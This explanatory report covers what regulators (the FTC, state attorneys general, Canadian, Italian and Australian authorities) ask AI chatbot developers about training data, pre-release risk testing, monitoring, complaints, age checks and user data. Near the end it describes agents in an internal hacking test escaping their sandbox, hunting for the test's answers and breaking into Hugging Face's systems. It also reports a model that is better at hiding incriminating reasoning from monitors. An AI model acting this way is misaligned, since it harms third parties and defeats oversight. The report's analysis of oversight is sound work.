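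The federal commissioner accepted that the tool and OpenAI's other measures could reduce the risk significantly, and declared the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved". The provincial regulators were stricter. British Columbia and Alberta left the consent issue unresolved because their laws allow consent to be assumed only under specific conditions, which better filtering doesn't meet. Quebec considered both consent and the retention of data unresolved. On consent, this was partly because OpenAI could not show that it had documented whether people knew, when they first gave their information to a website, that others might collect it. Quebec's law requires the company to justify its collection, so a gap in the records counts against it. In an FTC lawsuit, the agency would normally have to prove the violation, so the same gap might help the company.

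OpenAI promised to publish a fuller explanation of its data sources within three months and to send the regulators quarterly reports until it had met all its commitments.

In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority issued an order against OpenAI over several alleged violations, including a failure to notify it of a data breach in March 2023. OpenAI OpCo challenged the order in Rome's civil court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), which annulled all of it on March 18, 2026. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the court did so because of a jurisdictional problem and never considered whether OpenAI had broken the rules. The judgment therefore gives no guidance on what training records a developer should have.

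### Why complete answers are hard

Some of these questions are difficult even for a developer that wants to cooperate fully, partly because of the amount of web text involved. Common Crawl, a public archive that OpenAI used as one of its sources, holds more than 250 billion pages collected over 17 years. Many of those pages have since changed or disappeared, and many contain information that someone posted about another person. No developer can establish who wrote each page and whether everyone mentioned in it agreed.

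Searching the data is also hard. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners that its training data has no index of individuals, so engineers must build a custom search to find one person's details. A search for a common name also returns text about everyone else who has it. The difficulty is real, but OpenAI chose to collect the data in this form, and the regulators did not accept the difficulty as a full excuse for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

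Even a complete list of sources would not show which of them caused a particular answer. Training adjusts billions of weights repeatedly, and each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones. OpenAI said it had no record of which pieces of data had changed which weights, and that it could not feasibly remove what a trained model had learned from one item. When someone asks it to delete their information, OpenAI blocks that information from ChatGPT's replies and filters it out of future training. In the fever medicine example, the company could identify the base model and its datasets but not the web page from which the model learned the adult dose.

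Keeping the data would at least allow later checks, but it also preserves personal information that privacy law may require a developer to delete. OpenAI had no fixed schedule for deleting its raw web data. It argued that it needed the data to repeat training runs, examine how the data affected the results, and improve its filters. An investigator would want the data for the first two purposes as well. The federal commissioner was willing to let OpenAI keep old datasets in a locked archive, provided they were lawfully collected. Quebec's regulator recommended that OpenAI either tell users about this use or destroy or anonymize their information once it had served its original purpose.

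Synthetic data, meaning text that an AI model generates for use in training, further complicates the question of origin. The Canadian regulators suggested synthetic data as a way to use less personal information. A developer can truthfully say that it scraped none of this text, but the model that generated it may well have been trained on scraped web pages. A useful answer would have to name that model and describe its training data and the prompts that produced the text.

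The same difficulty arises when one model is derived from another. A company can fine-tune a model that someone else has published, or train its own on another model's replies, as one cloud company in the FTC's earlier partnership study planned to do. Specification 11 requires a description of the data only "if You developed the relevant AI Model", and the order doesn't specify whether fine-tuning another company's model counts as developing it. If it doesn't, the company could name the original developer without describing the original data. The FTC would then have to ask the original developer, which might be outside the United States or object that its data is a trade secret.

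Finally, products change often, sometimes without announcement. A company can replace the model, the system prompt or a filter while keeping the product's name the same. A company that revised one product's prompt every week from January 2022 to September 2025 would have nearly 200 versions to account for. The FTC asked for an explanation of each "material" change, which keeps the task manageable but lets the company decide first which changes are material. The one-sentence instruction in the fever medicine example lasted eight days, and a lawyer listing material changes could easily leave it out.

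## What are developers asked about risks assessed before release?

In its 2023 civil investigative demand, the FTC told OpenAI to describe how it assessed risk and safety before releasing a new product based on a large language model, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI facing FTC investigation over potentially deceptive business practices* (2023). Most of the FTC's other questions about risk were narrower and concerned the people a chatbot might talk about, who might never have used it.

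OpenAI had to explain how it tested whether its models would make false, misleading or disparaging statements about real people, how it tried to prevent such statements, and how it handled reports of them. Mintz adds that the FTC asked how OpenAI decided whether someone was a "public figure", and whether its models treated that person differently. US defamation law also treats public figures differently, requiring them to prove more than private people to win a case.

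True statements can also do harm, for instance if a chatbot gives a stalker someone's home address. According to Alston & Bird, the FTC asked what OpenAI had done to identify authorized uses that could lead a model to reveal accurate personal information. An answer that covered only hackers and people who broke OpenAI's rules would therefore have been incomplete.

For other harms, the FTC used a list from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a March 2023 report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards. The FTC asked about complaints that a model had caused any of the "safety challenges" described in the card, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz.

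Senator Ted Cruz objected to this in the letter on Senate Commerce Committee letterhead, because the list included "harms of representation" and "disinformation", which Congress had not prohibited. He also argued that the FTC had traditionally looked at the harm from a product's use, not at its design, and compared the new approach to regulating the design of cell phones to enforce the do-not-call registry. The comparison is weak for chatbots because they write the harmful messages themselves, rather than transmitting a caller's words as a phone does.

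Two years later, the FTC explicitly asked about design, although all three commissioners who voted for the 2025 orders were Republicans, like Cruz. The FTC defined a negative impact as any actual or potential adverse effect related to a chatbot's outputs, usage, design elements or software architecture. This definition still covers harm from a false statement about a neighbor, but also harm to a teenager who chats until four in the morning, even if every reply was polite and true.

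The FTC also asked for much more detail about individual decisions in 2025 than in 2023. Specification 12 of the 2025 order covers rejected safeguards and who approved a release. Law firms' summaries of the 2023 demand to OpenAI mention neither subject, though part of that demand is not public.

### Specification 12

The FTC required companies to describe, for each chatbot product, their standards for release and every assessment of negative impacts they carried out before releasing the first version. They had to do the same for each later version with materially different features, capabilities, accuracy or reliability. The FTC defined an assessment as any detection, measurement or analysis of how common or severe a negative impact was, which includes an engineer's spreadsheet as well as a formal report.

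The FTC required each company to explain how it chose what to monitor and how it developed its tests, metrics and thresholds. It did not supply a list of harms to test for. What a company chooses to monitor matters because it won't have bad results to report for problems it never tests for.

In October 2025, for example, OpenAI published scores for two versions of GPT-5 on deliberately difficult conversations, where 1 is a perfect score. The August version scored 0.273 on mental health and 0.507 on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The October version scored 0.926 and 0.976. OpenAI described these evaluations as new, so it may well have released the August version without them. If so, a regulator who asked for the August test results would have received nothing on either subject, and would have learned of the gap only from an account of how OpenAI chose its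 tests.

Companies also had to report any analysis of their "Common Complaint Topics", the ten most frequent subjects of complaint that they did not already treat as negative impacts. For example, if users often complained that a character pleaded with them whenever they tried to leave, the company would have to say whether it had analyzed this before releasing the next version, even if it regarded the pleading as good storytelling.

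Developers are next asked for the model's version and release date. These details matter because a model can change a great deal in its last weeks before launch. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes one such change. SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, got access to OpenAI's model on October 26, 2026, and reported its first findings four days later. With one layer of protection switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, while variants with the full set of safeguards refused throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request, and released the model on November 17. A company that reported only the result for "GPT-6.2 Astra" would leave investigators unsure which variant it meant.

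The FTC asked for the date of release but not the date of the assessment. Staff would probably find the assessment date in the documents, and they would want it because a developer has much more time to fix a problem found two months before launch than one found the night before.

Each company also had to give the job titles, technical expertise and professional credentials of the main people involved in each assessment, and say whether the people who set its standards and tests were employees or outsiders. These details help staff judge the quality of the tests. For example, engineers with no clinical training might count a reply to a suicidal user as safe because it includes a hotline number, and miss that the rest of the reply agrees with the user's reasons for dying.

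### An invented release decision

To illustrate the remaining parts of Specification 12, suppose a company is about to release version 4 of its chatbot. Two software engineers send the chatbot 10,000 prompts from imaginary users who are thinking about self-harm. The company's standard requires safe responses to at least 99% of the prompts, so it allows at most 100 unsafe responses. Version 4 responds safely to 98.2%, giving 180 unsafe responses.

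A colleague proposes a filter that blocks suspicious replies. It raises the rate to 99.3%, leaving 70 unsafe replies, but it also wrongly refuses 3% of harmless requests. The vice president of product decides to release version 4 without the filter.

| Entry in the company's record | Where the FTC asked for it | A vague answer | What the vague answer hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested self-harm because users of version 3 had complained | 12(a), 12(d)(iv) | "We test a range of sensitive topics" | The company already knew of a problem |
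| Version 4, released June 3 | 12(d)(i) and (ii) | "Our current model" | Whether the company released the version it tested |
| Two software engineers ran the test | 12(c), 12(d)(iii) | "A dedicated team" | No clinician took part |
| Required rate: 99% | 12(d)(v) | "High internal standards" | The company had set a number |
| Measured rate: 98.2% of 10,000 prompts | Opening sentence of 12 | "Strong performance" | Version 4 missed the required rate |
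| Filter: 99.3% safe, 3% of harmless requests refused | 11(f), 12(b), 12(d)(vi) | "We evaluated further safeguards" | One of them would have met the standard |
| Rejected because of wrong refusals | 12(d)(vi) | "Not suitable for launch" | What the company gained by accepting the risk |
| Approved by the vice president of product | 12(d)(vii) | "Company leadership" | Whether anyone responsible for safety made the decision |

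The measured rate is the most important entry, yet none of the lettered parts clearly requires it. Part (d)(v) covers the metrics and thresholds the company used, but not the scores. The opening sentence does cover the score, because it requires a detailed description of each assessment, and the definition of an assessment includes any measurement. But a company that answered only the lettered parts could give the 99% and leave out the 98.2%, and FTC staff would have to notice the omission and ask again.

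They would also need the number of prompts. With 10,000 prompts, chance could plausibly move the result by about 0.25 percentage points in either direction, so version 4 almost certainly fell short. With 500, the margin would be about 1.2 points, and the company could argue that version 4 might have met the standard. The FTC did not directly ask for the size of each test, though a full description of the "testing protocols" in part (a) should include it.

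The company could defend its decision to reject the filter. Suppose the chatbot gets a million harmless requests a day and 5,000 that resemble the test prompts. If the test results held in real use, version 4 would give 90 unsafe replies a day without the filter and 35 with it. The filter would prevent 55 unsafe replies a day but refuse 30,000 harmless requests, including some from nurses and from people worried about a friend.

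The company's decision would be harder to defend if it had never considered a narrower filter. If teenagers sent a tenth of the harmless requests, a filter only on their accounts would refuse 3,000 harmless requests a day, and it would protect the group that the FTC's study was mainly about. The FTC asked about measures tailored to different age groups, so a company would have to say whether it had considered such a filter.

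### Rejected safeguards and approvers

The FTC's definition of a mitigation measure includes filters, retraining, default settings, time limits, parental controls and referrals to suicide prevention services. Companies had to list every measure they considered or tested for each negative impact they identified, say whether they implemented it, and explain why they rejected any they did not use.

This information is directly relevant to the legal test for unfairness, which weighs injury to consumers against benefits. In the invented case, the company's own record estimates the unsafe replies and what users would lose if the company prevented them. The rejected filter also shows that a safer product was technically possible. Without that evidence, the company could say that 98.2% was the best anyone could do.

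However, rejecting a measure doesn't prove bad faith, because any competent safety team will reject many ideas that don't work or that duplicate a safeguard the product already has. A company with a long list may have worked harder. The question could even discourage good practice, since employees who expect a regulator to read their rejected ideas may write fewer of them down. The FTC also left "considered" undefined, so one company might include a suggestion that an engineer made once on Slack, while another might include only the proposals that reached a committee.

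The FTC asked for the approver's job title and areas of expertise but not their name. The title is enough to show whether the person in charge of safety could stop a release or only advise on it. Names, which would matter if the FTC later wanted to hold an individual liable, would probably appear anyway in the emails and meeting notes that a company produced to support its answer. Staff would also want to know what the approver had seen, because approving a release after reading "strong performance" on a slide is a different decision from approving it after reading "98.2%, below standard".

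### Sexual content and minors

Specification 10 covers a company's decisions about sexual conversations, whether or not the company considered them harmful. That includes a decision to allow more of them in order to attract subscribers, and the documents that show how the company reached that decision. A company could leave these conversations out of its answer to Specification 12, however, by arguing that romance between an adult and a chatbot is not an adverse effect.

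Companies also had to report how their decisions affected minors, and those effects may differ from what the companies intended. In a hypothetical case, a company relaxes its filter for adults, and the share of replies to adults that are sexually themed rises from 2% to 5%, as planned. The share for accounts registered to minors also rises, from 0.1% to 0.4%, because the new filter sometimes fails to check the user's age. The company's written policy still bans these replies for minors, so an investigator who read only the policy would conclude that nothing had changed for them.

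In these statistics, a 15-year-old who registered as an adult counts as an adult. The FTC also didn't define "sexually themed", so one company might count only explicit descriptions of sex while another included flirting. The second would look worse even if the two products behaved identically. This is a serious weakness in a study meant to compare seven companies, unless staff agreed on a common definition with them afterwards.

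### Research that links a product to harm

Test prompts can only show what a chatbot says, so a company has to study users to find out how the chatbot affects them. The company could reach its 99% target and still not know whether people who chat for four hours a day become lonelier.

In Specification 19, the FTC asked for all research that found or examined a possible relationship between a product and any negative impact, including outside research that the company knew of and had accessed. For example, if an employee had downloaded a university study on chatbots and loneliness, the company would have trouble claiming later that nobody had raised a possible link between the two.

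For each study, companies had to provide:

- the title, and the dates on which it began and ended;
- the people who conducted and oversaw it;
- the number and ages of the subjects;
- the goals, the method and the types of data;
- the findings, and any recommendations based on them.

Here the FTC did ask for names, along with email addresses and usernames, so it could contact the researchers. The dates could show that the company abandoned a study halfway, perhaps because early results looked bad, though companies also drop studies when the money runs out or the researcher leaves. The recommendations may be the most revealing. If researchers advised a time limit for teenagers and the company never introduced one, FTC staff can look for the reason in the company's answers about rejected measures.

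Specification 19 also covers research on how often and how long people chat, even if nobody connected it with harm. Staff can then consider studies together, such as one finding that a new voice makes conversations longer and another finding that heavy users sleep badly. A company that had both studies had reason to investigate further before releasing the voice. The second study would not prove that the chatbot causes poor sleep, since people who can't sleep may turn to a chatbot when nobody else is awake.

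Specification 20 covers research on settings that users can change, including parental controls. Companies had to say whether each setting was on by default, whether it differed between age groups and how many people had opted in. The opt-in numbers can show that few people use the safeguards a company lists. If 12,000 of a million teenage users have turned on a time limit, it protects at most 1.2% of them. The FTC did not ask how many people had switched off a protection that was on by default, so a company could describe a default time limit in full without mentioning that most teenagers had disabled it.

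### What a published system card already answers

Developers now publish some of this information voluntarily or because the law requires it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a detailed example, answers several of the questions in Specification 12 without an FTC order.

| Question in Specification 12 | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Which version? | GPT-6 Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
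| When did the company release it? | September 3, 2026 |
| Which negative impacts did it evaluate for minors? | Self-harm, sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities |
| What was the main metric? | The rate of responses and actions that OpenAI's safety policies do not disallow |
| How did safeguards affect users? | Astra refused fewer harmless requests than earlier models |
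| Which measures did it tailor to age groups? | Stricter training for users under 18, limits on sensitive content, reminders to take a break, tools for parents |
| Did outsiders take part? | Yes, including Gray Swan, which tested resistance to malicious instructions hidden in other content |

OpenAI also reported some unfavorable results. For example, it found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it, which makes Astra harder to monitor.

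For the system card, OpenAI ran its general safety tests on the model without the safeguards that a product adds, while the FTC asked about each product as people use it. The published scores could therefore make the product look less safe than it is. OpenAI also built the tests from difficult cases and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

OpenAI said that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of the tests for users under 18. A model can improve on its predecessor and still miss a reasonable standard, so the FTC also asked for thresholds. OpenAI does describe a threshold for cybersecurity. It classed Astra as "Critical", its term for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and strengthened its safeguards in response.

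Published figures can also change. On September 22, almost three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the earlier tests incorrectly. It disclosed the correction in the card's change log. An investigator judging the decision to release Astra would need the figures that the approver had at the time.

Other cards describe models that became worse in some respects. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had regressed in some of their responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the system prompt on claude.ai, its chatbot site, had largely fixed the problem. This mitigation applies only on Anthropic's site, so another company that builds a chatbot on either model would need its own fix.

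OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, a day before it began giving free ChatGPT users GPT-6 Luna. In the tests for users under 18, Luna scored 0.734 on emotional reliance, down from 0.927 for the model it replaced, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026). A parent can tell from these scores that Luna did worse than the earlier model. If the FTC asked OpenAI the questions in Specification 12 about this release, the company would also have to state the score it required, list each measure it considered for teenagers, and give the job title of the person who approved Luna.

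## What are developers asked about monitoring, complaints and user data?

Once a chatbot is in use, its developer can see real users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and no longer has to rely on test prompts. In Specifications 13 to 17 of its 2025 order, the FTC asked what each company had done with those messages and replies.

### Finding harmful conversations

People can't read every conversation on a popular chatbot, so companies usually rely on classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "possible self-harm". Human reviewers may read some of what the classifier flags, and complaints reveal some of what it misses. Specification 13 required companies to describe these methods, all their post-release assessments of negative impacts, and the qualifications of the main people involved. The FTC did not directly ask how often a classifier was wrong.

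In Specification 15, the FTC asked about every output that a company had associated with a negative impact and every user message that broke a rule. For each one, the company had to give the date, the user's age group, the type of harm or violation, any warning or penalty, and any mitigation measure it introduced in response. The FTC set no time limit. A large developer might have millions of such cases, so its lawyers would probably try to negotiate submitting a spreadsheet or a sample.

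The number of cases a company reports depends partly on how many conversations it reviews. If one company reviews 1,000 conversations a week and finds 20 harmful replies, and another reviews 100 and finds two, the first reports ten times as many cases even though both products fail at the same rate. To compare them fairly, FTC staff would need the number of conversations reviewed, which is not on the list in Specification 15.

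Companies also had to produce their rules for using the product and creating characters, explain how they approved new characters, and describe any enforcement by outside firms.

Specification 14 covers safeguards that a company considered after release. The FTC explicitly asked for test results, which it had not done in the lettered parts of Specification 12. It also asked which measures the company had removed and why. For example, a company might add a reminder to take a break, find that it shortens teenagers' sessions from 70 minutes to 55, and drop it two months later. An investigator who looked only at the current product would not know that the reminder had existed.

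### Age checks

Safeguards for teenagers depend on knowing which users are teenagers, so Specification 16 covers every method of checking or estimating age that a company had used or considered, its reasons for rejecting any of them, and all related tests. Companies also had to explain what they did when something a user said revealed their age, for instance when someone registered as an adult mentioned a seventh-grade math test.

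OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had built age prediction into ChatGPT, as Condon reported. Age prediction estimates a user's age instead of relying on the birth date they typed in. On a service with one million teenagers and nine million adults, a system that is wrong about 5% of each group would treat 50,000 teenagers as adults and 450,000 adults as teenagers, so about a third of the accounts with teenage settings would belong to adults. If the company adjusted the system to misclassify fewer adults, it would probably let more teenagers through. The test results that the FTC asked for could show which error a company had chosen to reduce.

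US law generally requires a company to get a parent's consent before it collects personal information online from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or the company actually knows the user's age. In Specification 17, the FTC asked for the number of complaints indicating that a user might be a child. A company that had received 400 such complaints would have trouble claiming it didn't know children were using its product.

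### Complaints and warnings from staff

The FTC required companies to state, for each month, how many complaints about outputs they received, by topic and age group, and how many they escalated, investigated or resolved. It didn't require an age breakdown for the second figure, so that figure wouldn't show whether complaints about teenagers got more attention. A company could also combine the three kinds of action into one number, which wouldn't show whether it had solved the problems or merely forwarded them to another team.

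Complaint counts also need to be compared with the number of users. If complaints about teenagers rise from 200 a month to 300 while the number of teenage users doubles, the rate per user has fallen by a quarter. A more visible complaint button could also cause the rise.

As well as counts, the FTC demanded the text of all complaints on a long list of subjects, including parental controls, personal information and young users, with identifying details removed. Staff can use the text to check the company's categories. For example, a parent might write that their son chats until 3 a.m. and has stopped seeing his friends. If the company files this under "account settings", the monthly table will be misleading, but staff can find the error by reading the complaint.

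Companies also had to produce all documents about concerns that employees, agents or contractors had raised, together with the company's analysis and any measures it considered. Commissioner Holyoak's reason was that employees might have warned their companies about releasing chatbots without doing enough to protect young users. A dated warning is strong evidence that a company knew of a possible problem, but it doesn't prove that the employee was right, so the company's analysis matters too.

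### Typical users and heavy users

Specification 8 required monthly statistics on how many people use each product and how much they use it. Companies had to give the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile for sessions per day, minutes per session, minutes per day, minutes per month and number of characters tried. Half of users are at or below the median, and 95% are at or below the 95th percentile.

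The FTC did not ask for the mean, which would be a poor guide to typical use. Suppose 90 of 100 users spend 10 minutes a day with a chatbot and the other 10 spend 240 minutes. The mean is 33 minutes, which matches neither group. The table also shows the case with only four heavy users.

| Minutes per day | 10 heavy users in 100 | 4 heavy users in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33 | 19.2 |
| Median | 10 | 10 |
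| 75th percentile | 10 | 10 |
| 95th percentile | 240 | 10 |

In the first case, nobody spends close to 33 minutes a day, and only the 95th percentile shows the people who spend four hours. In the second case, even the 95th percentile misses them. On a service with 10 million users, 4% is 400,000 people.

The breakdown by age group can solve part of this problem. If the 100 users include 15 teenagers, and all four heavy users are teenagers, the 95th percentile for teenagers is 240 minutes. Heavy users would still not show up in the figures if they were a small share of every age group.

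Schools have reported that some 13-year-olds in Australia chat with these products for as much as five hours a day (Insurance Journal, 2025). Such reports show that extreme use happens but not how common it is. Usage percentiles for teenagers would help to answer that.

The FTC let each company define a chat session, provided it explained the definition. If one company ends a session after five minutes of inactivity and another after an hour, the first will report more and shorter sessions for the same user behavior. Session figures are therefore harder to compare across companies than minutes of use per day.

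Specifications 18 and 21 cover measurements that companies had chosen to make. Companies had to explain how they tracked and categorized users' behavior, including any profiles based on what people wrote. They also had to provide all internal metrics on minors' usage patterns, such as the time of day and the words or behavior that triggered a review. These metrics could show that a company knew how many 14-year-olds were chatting after midnight on school nights. There might be an innocent reason, such as homework, but a company with those numbers could have looked into it.

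### What happens to personal data

The FTC's definition of personal information includes everything a user writes to the chatbot, its replies, and anything inferred from them. If a user writes "Dad lost his job and I can't sleep", the message is personal information, and so is a note in the chatbot's memory that the user is anxious and short of money.

For each category of user data, including summaries and inferences, Specification 22 requires a company to state where the data came from, why it was collected, where and for how long it is stored, who can see it, which other companies receive it, and what they can use it for. The company must also describe any steps it takes to log and audit access. Without an access log, it may have no way to find out which employees broke a rule against reading private conversations.

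The FTC's questions about deletion are particularly detailed. Companies had to say what users could delete, whether parents could also request deletion, and how long the data remained afterwards. They also had to disclose copies made for product development. A conversation that a user has deleted may still exist in a dataset for fine-tuning. The FTC asked separately about differences between subscribers, other registered users and people without an account. It also demanded all privacy impact assessments, in which a company analyzes the risks in how it handles personal data.

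Many of these questions repeat ones from the FTC's 2023 civil investigative demand to OpenAI. According to ArentFox Schiff, the FTC also asked when OpenAI did not honor requests to delete data or opt out of its collection.

The 2023 demand also covered an incident on March 20, 2023, when some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to a bug in open-source software that ChatGPT used to fetch temporarily stored data. The servers reused connections for many requests. If a server canceled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it, even if that request came from a different user. A change that OpenAI made at 1 a.m. Pacific time caused many more cancellations and therefore more mix-ups.

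The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiration dates of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed that extremely few people had their data actually seen by someone else.

The FTC asked OpenAI how many users the incident affected, what kinds of information it exposed and how the company responded. OpenAI's public account already answers much of this, but it doesn't say how many people the 1.2% represents, and it has no figure at all for exposed conversation titles. (ArentFox Schiff and Alston & Bird both date the incident to 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Logan gives the correct year.)

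OpenAI also had to report other security incidents, including prompt injection attacks, in which someone writes instructions that make a model ignore its rules. It had to explain how it tested and audited plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services and can expose a user's data even if OpenAI's own servers are secure.

### What the states added

The multistate subpoena that OpenAI received in June 2026 covers many of the same subjects, and the states also asked about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Engadget's *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* attributes this to the Wall Street Journal.

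Models can become sycophantic because developers fine-tune them partly on people's ratings, and people often prefer an answer that agrees with them. A user who says they have stopped taking their medication because they feel fine may rate "Trust your instincts" above "Call your doctor first". The FTC's definition of a negative impact is broad enough to cover sycophancy, but a company could argue that an agreeable reply has no adverse effect. The company would have much more trouble arguing this to a regulator that has asked about sycophancy directly.

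The states also asked about older people, according to Reuters. The FTC's 2025 order can't show much about them because its standard age groups combine everyone aged 25 or over. If people over 75 were spending six hours a day with a companion chatbot, data from younger adults would probably obscure this.

The states also singled out health data, which the FTC had included only as one item in its long definition of personal information. People tell chatbots about symptoms, pregnancies and diagnoses, so a company may hold a lot of health data without having asked for any.

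### What four companies told Australia

The FTC has not published the answers to its 2025 order, but Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has published a summary of answers to similar questions. On October 16, 2025, it sent legal notices to four companies that offer AI companions: Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Chai Research, Chub AI and Glimpse.AI (which runs Nomi). eSafety said companies that ignored the notices could face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

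The regulator left out OpenAI because it was focusing on companion products and the relevant industry code did not cover ChatGPT until March 2026. The distinction between companions and assistants matters less to children. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026) describes a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, in which 54% of those who had used an AI companion or assistant had done so for purposes such as talking about their feelings or getting advice.

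The notices covered July to September 2025 and asked about age checks, enforcement, safety staff, models, training data, and the detection of harmful prompts and outputs.

| Answer | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed user reports: pornography | 3,164 | 504 | Not mentioned in its rules | 0 |
| Confirmed user reports: child sexual exploitation and abuse | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
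| Confirmed user reports: self-harm | 642 | 28 | Not mentioned in its rules | 2 |
| Staff responsible for trust and safety | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Used people's conversations for fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

eSafety counted these reports worldwide, but only those that the company had confirmed as violations of its own terms. Chub AI's terms did not mention pornography, so it had no violations to confirm. Character.AI has the worst numbers in the table, but it also has the most safety staff and probably more users than the others. Of its 37 safety staff, 11 were contractors. The FTC asked only for the number of employees, which would have been 26.

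None of the four had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings or users' stated ages, and Chai took no action when it found users below its minimum age. Chub AI blocked explicit companions in Australia but showed some users a message that ended "Please use a VPN", which can hide the country someone is in.

eSafety also asked for the error rate of each detection tool, which it defined as the percentage of all predictions that were wrong. Chub AI had no such figures, Nomi no longer recorded them, and Chai answered only "high", "medium" or "low". Character.AI said its methods did not produce an error rate and that it measured precision and recall, among other things. Recall is the share of harmful messages that a tool catches, and precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful.

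Character.AI had a point, because a useless filter can have a lower error rate than a useful one. Suppose 1,000 of a million messages are about suicide. A filter that never flags anything is wrong 1,000 times, an error rate of 0.1%. A second filter catches 900 of the 1,000 but also flags 5,000 harmless messages, so it is wrong 5,100 times, an error rate of 0.51%. Its recall, the share of messages about suicide that it catches, is 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are about suicide, is about 15%. A regulator that wants to know whether a filter works should ask for recall and precision, and eSafety's summary gives neither for any of the companies.

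Written answers can also leave basic facts unclear. eSafety found that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their prompts, but Chai said that it passed such messages to a different model, which provided "resources and de-escalation". The summary doesn't explain this discrepancy, which a few dozen test conversations would probably resolve. In November 2026 the eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, argued that company policies and assurances are not enough to establish whether safeguards work, and called for powers to examine systems independently, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

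After receiving the notices, Chub AI withdrew from Australia, Character.AI introduced age checks there and removed chat for under-18s, and Chai ended free access, according to eSafety. New Australian rules on age-restricted material, which took effect in March 2026, may also have prompted these changes.

### Keeping conversations or deleting them

A company needs old conversations to investigate complaints properly, but it also has to justify keeping them. Logan linked the FTC's 2023 questions about collection and retention to data minimization, the principle that a company should collect only the personal data it needs and keep it no longer than necessary. The March 2023 exposure is a good argument for this principle, since a bug can't expose conversations that have been deleted.

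The incident also shows why companies need records. OpenAI combined several sources of data to work out which subscribers to notify, and improved its logging afterwards. Records matter even more when harm is discovered late. If a teenager deleted her conversations in January and her parents learned in July that a chatbot had encouraged her to stop eating, OpenAI's usual 30-day deletion period would have ended months earlier.

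One compromise is to delete the conversation text but keep a short record of each harmful case. A company could supply the details listed in the FTC's Specification 15 from such a record, because they don't include the words of the conversation. But with the text deleted, nobody could check whether a case labeled "mild distress" had involved a plan for suicide.

Removing names is another option, and the FTC used it for complaints. It also told companies to call before sending medical records or Social Security numbers, and to leave out sexually explicit images. Removing names protects people less well in long conversations, where someone may mention their school, their job and their sister's illness. It can also interfere with deletion, because a company that has removed every link between a conversation and the user can't find that conversation when the user later asks to have it erased.

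A company could also keep flagged conversations longer than the rest, but those would mostly be the cases its classifier had caught. To learn what the classifier missed, the company would need a random sample. If one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 10 dangerous ones, too few to say much about any one age group. The other 9,990 or so would be private conversations that the company had no other reason to keep.

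## What are developers asked after a safety incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's computers during an internal test. Alabama's attorney general asked about test plans, system logs and warnings from staff. The FTC's 2025 questions about users, complaints and age groups would reveal little about what went wrong, because no customer was using the models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

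The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find security flaws and write working attacks on them. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the models off the internet. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and left out the filters it uses in products, to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

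A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one. The agents escaped the sandbox and searched for the test's answers. They targeted Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, as a possible source. Between July 11 and 13, they used login details left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into parts of its systems. They downloaded four private code repositories, according to a technical report OpenAI published later.

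Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on July 16, before either Hugging Face or OpenAI knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. It reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI linked its models to the break-in on July 20 and announced this the next day.

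### Alabama's 16 requests

The Alabama Attorney General's August 20 subpoena gave OpenAI 25 days to respond, compared with 45 days in the FTC's 2025 order. Its key term, "July 2026 Intrusion", covers everything in the two companies' own accounts of the incident, as they stood on particular dates in August (OpenAI had already updated its post twice). The term also covers any other incident in July in which an OpenAI model accessed or used a computer, account or network without authorization.

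On a plain reading, that includes OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI would therefore also have to produce records of the agents' July attacks on its internal systems, including the activity it describes as separate from the Hugging Face break-in.

| Subject | Requests | What OpenAI had to provide |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | 1 | Everyone involved in the intrusion or the testing that led to it |
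| Systems touched | 3 | Every network, account, credential, database and device |
| Discovery | 4 | All materials on how OpenAI became aware of the intrusion |
| The model | 7 | All materials on the unreleased model |
| Safeguards | 5, 6, 14 | Safety measures for this test, and policies for all tests |
| Staff warnings | 8, 9, 14 | Names of people who raised concerns, and the related documents |
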